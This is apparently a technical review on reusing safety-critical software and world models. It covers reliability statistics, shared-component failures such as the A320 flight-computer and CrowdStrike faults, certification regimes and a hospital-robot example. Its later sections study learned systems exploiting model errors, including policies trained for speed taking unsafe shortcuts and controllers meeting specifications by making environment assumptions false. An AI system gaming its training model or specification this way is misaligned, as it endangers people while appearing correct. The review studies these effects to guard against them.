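The August 2026 study by Salako and Muhammad, on the monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre, quantifies what an assessor can miss by relying on a coarse log. Before seeing the record, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 9 billion decisions is wrong. The assessor then uses conservative Bayesian inference to try to reach 95 per cent confidence in a less demanding limit.

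The study compares logs that count failures with logs that also distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers. As long as the monitor has no failures, the extra detail makes no difference, and all the assessors need the same number of clean decisions.

After a single failure, their requirements differ enormously. For a monitor that had made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before it failed, these are the further clean decisions needed to restore 95 per cent confidence:

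| What the assessor knows | Further decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred | About 10¹⁰ |
| The type of failure, and a minimum probability for each type | About 10¹³ |
| The type of failure, but only a minimum for the two types combined | No number is enough |

The last result comes from the belief that a good monitor sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a danger. This belief is extreme, but a sceptic could have held it if there was no evidence against it. One missed danger would then prove that the monitor was bad. If the log does not show which type of failure occurred, the calculation cannot account for this possibility, so its answer is too optimistic.

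Suppose a million cars each make ten such decisions a second for 400 hours a year. The fleet would make 10¹⁰ decisions in about six hours and 10¹³ in about eight months. A manufacturer with the coarse log could therefore conclude by the end of the day that the fleet had recovered from the failure. Even eight months would be too short, because decisions a tenth of a second apart concern almost the same scene.

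If the log omits the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad advise the assessor to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the worst result. Two failures, for example, could be two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. A better log would record the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision. Someone would then have to establish whether each decision was right, which may require simulating what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened.

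The study is mathematical and uses synthetic example data. Its failure limits are illustrative and do not correspond to any ASIL. It also assumes that people label every failure correctly and that driving conditions stay the same. The exact numbers matter less than how much they change with one additional assumption. The number of further decisions required is 10¹³ if the assessor can rule out a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ for each type of failure, and infinite otherwise.

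The paper also relaxes the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence first rises as clean decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run could mean that the conditions were easy.

### The case for monitored, similar use

Supporters of operating evidence can accept this arithmetic, because many components do not need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate varies with the system, the evidence and what engineers know about similar systems. They were correcting readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not accept any claim better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so plants needed other protection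 as well. Demonstrating 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible on a test rig.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation even at SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level, although another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

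Similarity is also easier to establish for some products than for others. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) contrasts cars for public roads with vehicles that do limited tasks in protected places, such as driverless factory cranes and metro trains. An engineer can list most of what a metro train will meet on a new line and compare that with what it met on the old one. Clause 14 and Route 2S both require such a comparison, and the examples above on balance support that requirement.

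For less predictable uses, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose claiming reliability only for a limited period, for example a 90 per cent chance that self-driving software will cause no accident in the fleet over the next year. The company starts with a few vehicles and adds more as the clean record grows. With little prior knowledge, the chance that a record of t₀ clean hours will continue for another t hours is roughly t₀ / (t₀ + t), so nine million clean hours support a 90 per cent chance of one million more. A larger fleet reaches that million sooner, so the company has to reassess more often. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case values for such predictions. The method limits the risk at each stage, but other road users still bear that risk while the company gathers evidence.

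Critics also cannot point to the development record as a proven alternative. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. The calculation also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, which raises the problem of similarity again. In their view, aviation certification requires an extremely low failure probability but accepts evidence that cannot demonstrate it.

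Requiring both kinds of evidence is better. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for excellence in production and for independent checks that include statistical testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider this approach more realistic than aviation's. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software treats operating experience as supporting evidence, and the clean record EPRI reports for certified controllers is useful as such evidence.

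### Data that would settle the question

Companies could test whether records carry over by taking components that moved to a new use without modification, predicting each one's failure rate there from its old record, and comparing the prediction with the actual rate. They would have to choose the components before knowing the results, or successes would be over-represented. If all of 59 components stayed within their predicted limits, the companies could be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of similar transfers would too.

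Each comparison would need the number of demands of each kind in both uses, the software version, and every failure with its type. Warranty databases seldom contain all of this. Each comparison would also need enough operation in the new use to confirm the prediction, which is realistic for a failure limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand but not for 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs a second set of data, on how often software that passed a given level of development and verification later turned out to have a dangerous fault. An assessor could use these data to justify a prior confidence of 90 per cent, or find that it should be 60 per cent. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had gone 20 years without collecting them, and partly blamed commercial secrecy. Nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

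## Does sharing a component reduce errors or spread them?

A component that suits its new use may still contain a fault, and every product that shares the component will have that fault. If the fault makes several products fail, engineers call this a common cause failure. Supporters of sharing reply that many users can pay for better work than one project could afford, and that they find the remaining faults sooner. Whether sharing reduces errors overall depends on how likely separate teams are to make the same mistake, and on how quickly a correction reaches all users.

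### Twenty projects, one model or twenty

Imagine 20 projects that each need a model of the same machinery. If every project builds its own, each model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If the projects pool their money, they can build one model with only a 2 per cent chance of a flaw. The figures for separate models assume that one team's mistake makes another's no more likely:

| | Twenty separate models | One shared model |
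|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed projects | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that no project is flawed | 12 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Chance that at least 10 are flawed | 7 in a million | 2 per cent |
| Chance that all 20 are flawed | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 per cent |

If a flawed project does the same harm whatever happens to the others, sharing cuts the expected harm to a fifth. The benefit may be smaller if the projects back each other up, as hospitals do when they take each other's patients. Even then, sharing would be the worse choice only if 20 projects flawed together did more than five times the harm of 20 flawed separately.

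The advantage also depends on spending the pooled money on better work. If the shared model had the same 10 per cent chance of a flaw as the others, the expected number of flawed projects would still be two, but either every project would be flawed or none would.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The assumption of independence matters most for N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on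 a million more tests and compared the answers with those of another, thoroughly tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one such test would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of those tests too.

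About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its results. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. Experience did not prevent shared mistakes either, since the most experienced real-time programmer made several that others also made.

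The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so it cannot show how much overlap to expect in a large industrial system. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may still improve reliability, but by less than calculations that assume independent failures predict.

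### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered a reason why teams that never communicate can still fail together. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If a project chooses two programmers at random, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

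P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Assuming independence gives only the first term, the square of the average failure probability. The second term, the variance, is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Suppose 99 per cent of inputs never cause a failure, but each of the rest causes 10 per cent of independently written programs to fail. On average, a single program fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000.

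Adding versions of a program usually helps, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a majority vote among five programs reduces the failure probability about a hundredfold. If the programs failed independently, the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. On an input that more than half of all programmers would handle incorrectly, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

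The same effect changes the calculation for the 20 projects. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the machinery has some feature that modellers tend to misunderstand. If it does, each team's model has a 55 per cent chance of a serious flaw. Otherwise, the chance is 5 per cent. Each model's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least 10 of the 20 are flawed rises from 7 in a million to 7.5 per cent, well above the 2 per cent for a shared model. The chance that all 20 are flawed stays below one in a million. These numbers are invented, but they show that separate work may protect much less against widespread failure than the first table suggests.

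Teams can reduce the overlap by deliberately working in different ways. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model and shows that different development methods make joint failures less likely. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software particularly favours giving the systems different functions. One system might shut down a reactor when the temperature is too high, and another when the pressure is too high. The benefit shrinks if both use the same operating system or the same type of smart sensor. The task force also refuses to treat four systems that each fail on one demand in 10 as equivalent to one system that fails on one in 10,000.

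Comparing separate versions also helps detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software that turned the signals red whenever two separately written programs disagreed. The 20 projects could compare their models' predictions, but users of a single shared model would need another way to detect errors.

Cost used to be the main objection to writing several versions of the same program. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap AI-written code has prompted people to experiment with the idea again. But if the same AI model writes every version, they may all contain the same mistakes, so projects would have to measure how often the versions fail together.

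### Two faults in widely shared software

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command on a flight that AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall* identifies as JetBlue Flight 1230. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) reports 15 injuries and a diversion to Tampa. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Industry sources quoted in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) said about 6,000 aircraft were involved, more than half the global A320-family fleet.

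The suspected part was version L104 of a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. EASA ordered airlines to switch to version L103+ before the next flight, by replacing or modifying the computer. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 American aircraft. About 550 of them were in a configuration that might need the work, which would take an estimated three hours per aircraft. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) kept the ban on L104 in these aircraft but allowed approved versions besides L103+. It still described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

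The other fault was in CrowdStrike's security software. On 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers an update that made them crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike*). That was under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but hospitals and airlines suffered major disruption. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the main cause was a mismatch in the number of inputs, which the company's checks had missed.

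| | A320 flight computer | CrowdStrike update |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 6,000 aircraft | About 8.5 million computers |
| How the fault appeared | An incident on one flight | Crashes on many computers at once |
| Supplier's response | Alert to airlines 29 days after the flight | Withdrawal 78 minutes after release |
| Correction | Required before the next flight | About 99 per cent of Windows sensors online by 29 July, ten days later |

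CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but that did not repair computers already stuck restarting repeatedly. The withdrawal time comes from Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, and the recovery figure comes from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The A320 case supports the argument for sharing, because an incident on one aircraft led airlines to correct many others. Sharing helps in this way when a fault affects users at different times. Suppose a flaw in the shared model would cause a failure in each of the 20 projects once every 20 years on average. The first failure would come after about a year, and the other 19 projects could then correct the model before it failed them. A single project using the model alone would take 20 years on average to discover the flaw. But if something triggers the flaw everywhere at once,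 the other projects have no time to correct it after the first failure. The CrowdStrike update triggered failures this way, and a severe solar storm might have done so in the A320s.

A supplier can avoid some simultaneous failures by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, the damage could have been limited to about 85,000 machines. Using a variety of systems also limits how far a fault spreads. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unaffected.

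Wide use did not expose CrowdStrike's fault before a content release crashed computers in July. A timeline in The Hacker News (2024) lists four earlier releases of the same type of content, one in March and three in April.

Two famous cases cannot show whether shared components fail more often than separate ones. People notice a fault that grounds aircraft around the world, but 20 different faults in 20 small products may never make the news.

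### Getting the correction to every user

When a component fails for one user, others can benefit only if they hear about it. In American aviation, reports of failures go first to the FAA. FAA's *Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2023) explains how operators report failures in service, and FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010) explains how manufacturers report them. The FAA uses the operators' reports to spread news of defect trends quickly. An operator can file a report without knowing who else uses the component, but whoever passes the warning on has to know who those users are.

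An airworthiness directive has legal force. The FAA sent its emergency directive on the A320 computer to "all known U.S. owners and operators" on 28 November 2025, and it bound each of them on receipt. It took effect for everyone else on 6 January 2026, 39 days later. A directive can therefore bind users the FAA doesn't know about, but it takes longer to do so.

Such a list is possible because aircraft have registered owners. A component installed in several kinds of aircraft is harder to trace. EASA's directive applies only to certain Airbus models, so the agency also invites reports of similar problems with the same or similar components elsewhere.

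Open problem reports deal with faults that developers already know about but have not finished resolving when the authority approves a product. FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), which is not legally binding, divides them into four classes:

- "Significant" problems could lead to a major or worse failure, or break operating rules.
- "Functional" problems could affect what the product does, but less seriously.
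- "Process" problems are departures from the development process that cannot affect safety or function.
- "Life cycle data" problems are other deficiencies in the development records.

Developers should resolve a significant problem before approval unless they can show that its effect on safety is acceptable. If a problem could be either functional or significant depending on the installation, the supplier should classify it as significant.

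The supplier then sends the affected companies a summary that identifies the faulty item and explains the problem in terms they can understand, including the conditions in which it occurs and any limits on use. An integrator can then check whether those conditions occur in its own aircraft. The guidance also covers problems found after approval, and says a company should share reports among its own products when a problem may affect them. To warn other companies, the supplier has to know which of them use the component.

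A safety manual lists only the faults known when the supplier wrote it, so integrators also need notices of faults found later. Sending these notices requires knowing who uses the component, which is why the FAA's circular on reusable software components calls for a list of users.

IEC 62304 puts more of the burden on the medical device maker, who has to check the supplier's published anomaly list. This works even for an open-source library whose developers don't know who uses it. But a correction reaches the device maker only if someone has published the problem, and only when the maker next checks the list.

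A shared model could have both a public fault list and a register of users. If only 15 of the 20 projects had registered, a fault notice would reach those 15 directly, but the other five might continue to rely on the faulty model.

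## What a library world model could carry from one project to the next

Fault lists and user registers protect projects from mistakes in a model. But a model that was right for the project that built it can be wrong for the next one, even though it contains no mistake to report. An invented example shows how this can happen and how each certification regime would respond.

### A proof about people who walk

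Suppose a library contains a model in which people on foot can start, stop and turn as they like but never move faster than 1.5 metres a second. A manufacturer uses it to prove that a warehouse robot always stops before it reaches anyone. The robot travels at up to 1 metre a second, senses people at 2.5 metres and comes to rest within 0.8 seconds of sensing them. In that time the gap closes by at most (1.5 + 1) × 0.8 = 2.0 metres, so the proof holds with half a metre to spare.

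A hospital then buys the robot. Hospital staff may run to an emergency at 3 metres a second, so the gap can close by up to (3 + 1) × 0.8 = 3.2 metres. A runner could reach the robot about 0.6 seconds after it senses them, while it is still moving. The theorem covers only people who stay below 1.5 metres a second, so it is still true but no longer applies in the hospital.

The argument has a general form. If people move at up to v, the robot at up to u, the stopping time is T and the sensing distance is d, the robot stops in time whenever:

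(v + u) × T < d

This inequality applies at any site, but the value of v may differ between sites. The existing robot would be safe around people moving at up to about 2.1 metres a second. To allow for runners, the manufacturer would have to fit a sensor that reaches beyond 3.2 metres or, with the same stopping time, slow the robot to about 0.12 metres a second. A library would therefore do better to store the theorem without a fixed value for v, so that each site has to supply and justify its own.

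Engineers already share an assumption of this kind. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards around machines, sets speeds of 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand or arm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the walking speed to position a light curtain, and notes that a walking robot may also approach the curtain, so its speed adds to the person's. The invented model's limit is slightly lower than the standard's walking speed, and a reviewer should ask why. At 1.6 metres a second, the gap would close by 2.08 metres and the warehouse proof would still hold.

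Even this well-established figure has limits. ANSI's *Safety of machinery* (2010), a summary of the standard's previous edition, reports that practical experience supports the speeds but that the edition does not consider running, jumping or falling. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) lists the changes in the current edition, including a way to calculate the separation distance for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown.

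### The same model under six sets of rules

None of the regimes was written for a model of walking people, so the table applies each one by analogy. "The maker" means the company responsible for the hospital robot, and the model is assumed to be unchanged.

| The model treated as | What carries over | What someone must show again | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously developed software (DO-178C) | The proof and the development record | That the speed limit is a correct requirement for a hospital, and that the model works with the new system | The maker, for the authority to approve with the whole product |
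| A tool (DO-330) | The supplier's evidence that the model's code does what its documents state | What credit the proof earns in this project, and that the model works in the maker's own verifier | The maker, for the authority to accept |
| A proven-in-use candidate (ISO 26262, IEC 61508) | Experience from sites with matching conditions, so none from the warehouse | That the model is reliable around people who may run | The maker, starting a new record |
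| A compliant item (IEC 61508) | The certificate, within the limits in the safety manual | That nobody exceeds 1.5 metres a second, which is false here | The maker; for a higher limit, the supplier and an assessor |
| Software of unknown provenance (IEC 62304) | The version details and the list of known problems | What the robot needs from the model, and that other safeguards limit the harm if the model is wrong | The maker |
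| A model with a context of use (V&V 40, FDA guidance) | Checks of the code and of numerical error | How much the decision depends on the model, how serious an error would be, and whether the evidence applies to hospitals | The maker, for the regulator to review |

All six could reveal the problem, but some make it easier to miss. Under DO-178C, the model meets all its requirements, so the maker depends on a separate safety process to find that those requirements no longer suit the building. A safety manual states the speed limit, but the maker still has to read it and measure how fast people move. The credibility rules address most directly whether old evidence applies to new conditions. The rules for software of unknown provenance best limit the harm from a wrong answer, because they would lead the maker to add a safeguard such as a soft bumper that cuts the power on contact.

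Under the tool rules, if the maker uses the model only for proofs, the model resembles a prover and would need TQL-5 or TQL-4. But if the maker also trains the robot's controller in the model, the model's errors can affect the controller's behaviour, so the model is more like a code generator, which needs TQL-1 for level A software.

### A draft document for the model

A library model needs something like a safety manual, but with more about the world and less about the code. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) treats a safety claim as incomplete unless it states the operating assumptions, the model version, the measure used, the test conditions and the deepest consequence the evidence demonstrates. For example, a study might show that a model predicts well without showing that a robot using it behaves safely.

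The draft below applies this approach to the walking model. All its details are invented.

| Entry | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Version | Walking People 1.2, with digital fingerprints of the model and proof files, the proof checker's version, and the previous version in case users need to go back |
| Stated bounds | No person's body moves faster than 1.5 metres a second in any direction. The model sets no limit on where people go or how suddenly they turn. |
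| Domain of validity | Adults walking on level warehouse floors. Excludes running, falling, children, and anyone on wheels. |
| Validation data | 60,000 walks recorded on all shifts at three warehouses over 12 months. Highest speed 1.42 metres a second, with a measurement error of up to 0.05. |
| Known errors | The cameras lost some people behind high shelves. The recordings include no fire drills. The model leaves out arms, which can move faster than the body. |
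| Permitted combinations | Robot models that state a maximum speed and stopping time, and sensor models that state the distance at which they detect everyone. Not for systems that may startle people into running. Systems trained in this model need separate evidence. |
| Run-time checks | Measure the speed of everyone who approaches. Record any speed above 1.3 metres a second. Above 1.5, stop the robot and suspend reliance on the proof until someone has investigated. |
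| Conditions for withdrawal | A confirmed speed above 1.5 within the stated domain, an error in the proof or data, or 12 months without new measurements. The library notifies every registered user. |

The validation entry supports a weaker claim than the stated bound. If the 60,000 walks were independent and typical, the zero-failure calculation shows with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one walk in 20,000 exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that no walk exceeds it, so the document has to make this difference clear to anyone who combines the proof with other evidence.

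Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit a world model or monitor the relevant parts of it while the system runs. But if the hospital robot first senses a runner at 2.5 metres, it can record that the assumption has failed but may not be able to stop in time. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to measure the runner's speed before it starts to brake, its sensor needs a range of at least 4 metres. With a range of 2.5 metres, the check can still protect later users by triggering a withdrawal.

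Some researchers hope much of this information could become part of the model itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes reusable models in which every learned part has an explicit measure of its reliability. A verifier could then refuse to certify a plan that depended on a poorly tested part. The proposal is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of model error often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment.

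### Surroundings that change

A change impact analysis begins when someone edits a program. People can start to behave differently without any edit to the library, so no new version number would signal the change. For example, a warehouse might hire temporary staff, introduce delivery bonuses or move the canteen, and any of these could make people walk faster.

The robot may also change how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them. Warehouse workers could similarly learn that the robot always stops and start to dash in front of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points to a parallel in economics, the Lucas critique, according to which a policy based on a model of people's past behaviour can fail because people adapt to the policy. A long record of safe use might therefore make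 people less careful, which is why the draft document expires without new measurements.

A new site needs its own data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one hospital walk in 10,000 exceeds a proposed limit, the maker needs about 30,000 recorded walks with none above it. A busy corridor with 1,000 walks a day would supply them in a month. But if staff run to an emergency there once a month on average, a month of recordings has a 37 per cent chance of including no emergency. The maker would learn more by asking the staff when they run and recording those occasions.

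The hospital has to do this work itself, but the library can supply the measurement method, the theorem and a list of conditions that caused trouble elsewhere. These could save a lot of effort even if every site had to measure its own speeds.

### When a system learns to use the model's errors

Unlike ordinary software using a component, an AI system trained in a world model may in effect search the model for weaknesses, because training favours whatever scores well in the model, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

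Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a rarely visited shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data did not include the forklifts that drive there.

If an older, hand-written controller took this shortcut on one trip in 1,000, a record of 300,000 trips without a collision would include only about 300 trips through it. A new controller rewarded for speed in training might take it every time. When engineers move an ordinary component to a new system, its operational profile changes for reasons unrelated to its faults. Here, training can shift the profile towards the fault, so trouble-free use under one system is weaker evidence about the next. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that nobody can judge a world model's value separately from the learning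 method that uses it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, when policies can vary continuously, a world model must rank some worse policy above a better one unless it ranks all policies in their true order or treats them all as equal. A model therefore cannot fail to distinguish only some policies and still rank the rest correctly. This holds even when only policies close to the best are considered. The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states and actions, and it shows that misleading comparisons exist, not that training will find them or that they will matter.

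The paper also calculates how far ahead a system can plan before a large reversal becomes possible. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the safe number of steps is:

H = [(1 + g) + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ)] / 2

Here g is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, measured in total reward. The model's error, δ, is the largest difference between the model's probability for any set of outcomes and the true probability. With g = 1, an error of 1 per cent allows 11 steps and an error of 0.01 per cent allows 101. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, reducing the error by a factor of 100 extends the safe planning time from about one second to about ten.

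The walking model is harder to exploit because it bounds people's speed instead of predicting their movements. As long as people stay within that limit, the proof covers every movement they could make, so training has no gap to exploit. Training can exploit the model where people move faster than the limit. For example, a hospital robot might learn to prefer a wide, straight corridor because the trip is fast and safe according to the model, although staff run there in emergencies.

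### Systems that break the assumptions

A version of this problem occurs in formal methods, even without machine learning. In reactive synthesis, a program constructs a controller from a specification of the form "if the environment meets assumptions A, the system guarantees G". Such a statement is also true whenever A is false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) explains that a controller therefore counts as correct if it prevents the environment from meeting A.

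For the walking robot, A might be that nobody exceeds 1.5 metres a second and G that the robot never hits anyone. If the robot frightened people into running, A would be false, and the robot would satisfy the specification even if it then hit them. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a stricter requirement that prevents this: a system must never stop the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. The draft document's ban on systems that may startle people has the same purpose.

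Developers can weaken a proof in a similar way. If no controller can meet a specification, they may add assumptions until one can. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that the resulting assumptions may serve mainly to make a controller possible rather than to describe the real environment. To guard against this, a library's maintainers could ask contributors for the measurements behind each assumption and a record of when they added it.

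### Evidence from learned world models

The clearest recent example is *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026), which trained a policy to control a team of five heroes entirely inside a learned model of a computer game, then tested it in the real game. During training, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates.

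None of Kieto's measurements inside the model tracked the collapse. The policy's reward in the model, for example, had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. The warning signs were in the real game, where the heroes killed and died less often because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model rewarded safe play too much, and a penalty for deaths added to the effect.

The model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on its original data, but 1.79 times the real number on games played by the final policy. After Kieto kept retraining the model on the policy's newest games, the ratio fell to 1.16. To measure the benefit, Kieto trained policies in a frozen copy of each model. Policies from the retrained model won 58 per cent of real games on the favoured side of the map, compared with 49 per cent for those from the original. This is one researcher's report on one game and one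 opponent, but it shows that a model can pass validation on its original data and still mislead a system trained in it.

Robot models can have errors that consistently favour the system. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot actions and ran them in a simulator to see which failed. On one set of 484 failures, a released model rated 79 per cent as more likely to succeed than fail, with a score of 0.5 as the dividing line. Extra training on ordinary data made no difference. Adding verified failures to the training data lowered the figure to between 30 and 43 per cent across four retrained models.

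After the repair, the share of successful actions that the model wrongly rated as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent in the detailed comparison. On another set of tasks, the repaired model still distinguished success from failure no better than chance. For a library, these results suggest that a fix tested in one project may do little for another, and that validation data should include deliberate attempts to break the model, such as recordings of people asked to hurry.

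### How well the remedies work

Some systems show little sign of exploitation in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a controller that plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, and found small differences on one simulated task. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) point out that exploitation concentrates where a model has little data. In their method, people compare imagined outcomes and choose the more realistic one, starting with the cases where the model is least certain. This could help with obvious errors, such as a robot passing through a wall, but a person watching a simulated corridor could not tell that hospital staff run in the real one.

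Other researchers return to the real world during training. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed policy creates. In *WoVR* (2026), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues therefore retrained their model on data from the improved policy. They also started simulations close to the critical moments so that errors had less time to build up. With this method, one robot's average success rate on three real tasks rose from 51 to 80 per cent. A second robot improved only from 16 to 29 per cent. In a follow-up, *WoVR+* (2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues raised the success rate on a four-stage packing task from 30 to 75 per cent.

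These results are good evidence that an imperfect model can produce a better robot, but improvement alone does not prove safety. A success rate of four in five may be an improvement when a robot packs phones, but it is too low when the robot has to avoid people. The remedy also depends on frequent real-world testing. Kieto's project used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. A hospital can supply plenty of recordings of people walking, but it cannot let a robot hit people to find out where the model is wrong.

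Retraining also ties the model to a particular system, which matters for a shared library. A version corrected for one robot's behavior may be no better for another's, and someone has to check the evidence for every retrained version because each is a new component.

A maker could instead train the robot in one model and verify it against another, built by different people from different data. Wang and colleagues note that a simulated evaluation is worth more when the evaluator is independent of the system it evaluates. This independence diminishes if the maker keeps retraining the robot until it passes, because repeated selection also favours policies that suit the second model's errors. Kieto found a related effect even in the real game, where an early policy won 45 per cent of the games used to select it but only 34 per cent of games not used for any selection.

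A library could limit how often systems learn to take shortcuts in its models by keeping some models for final verification and recording every attempt against them. Its record of a model's trouble-free use would also need to name each system and state whether it was trained in that model. Otherwise, ten years of use with hand-written controllers would look like evidence about a system that had learned to take a shortcut.
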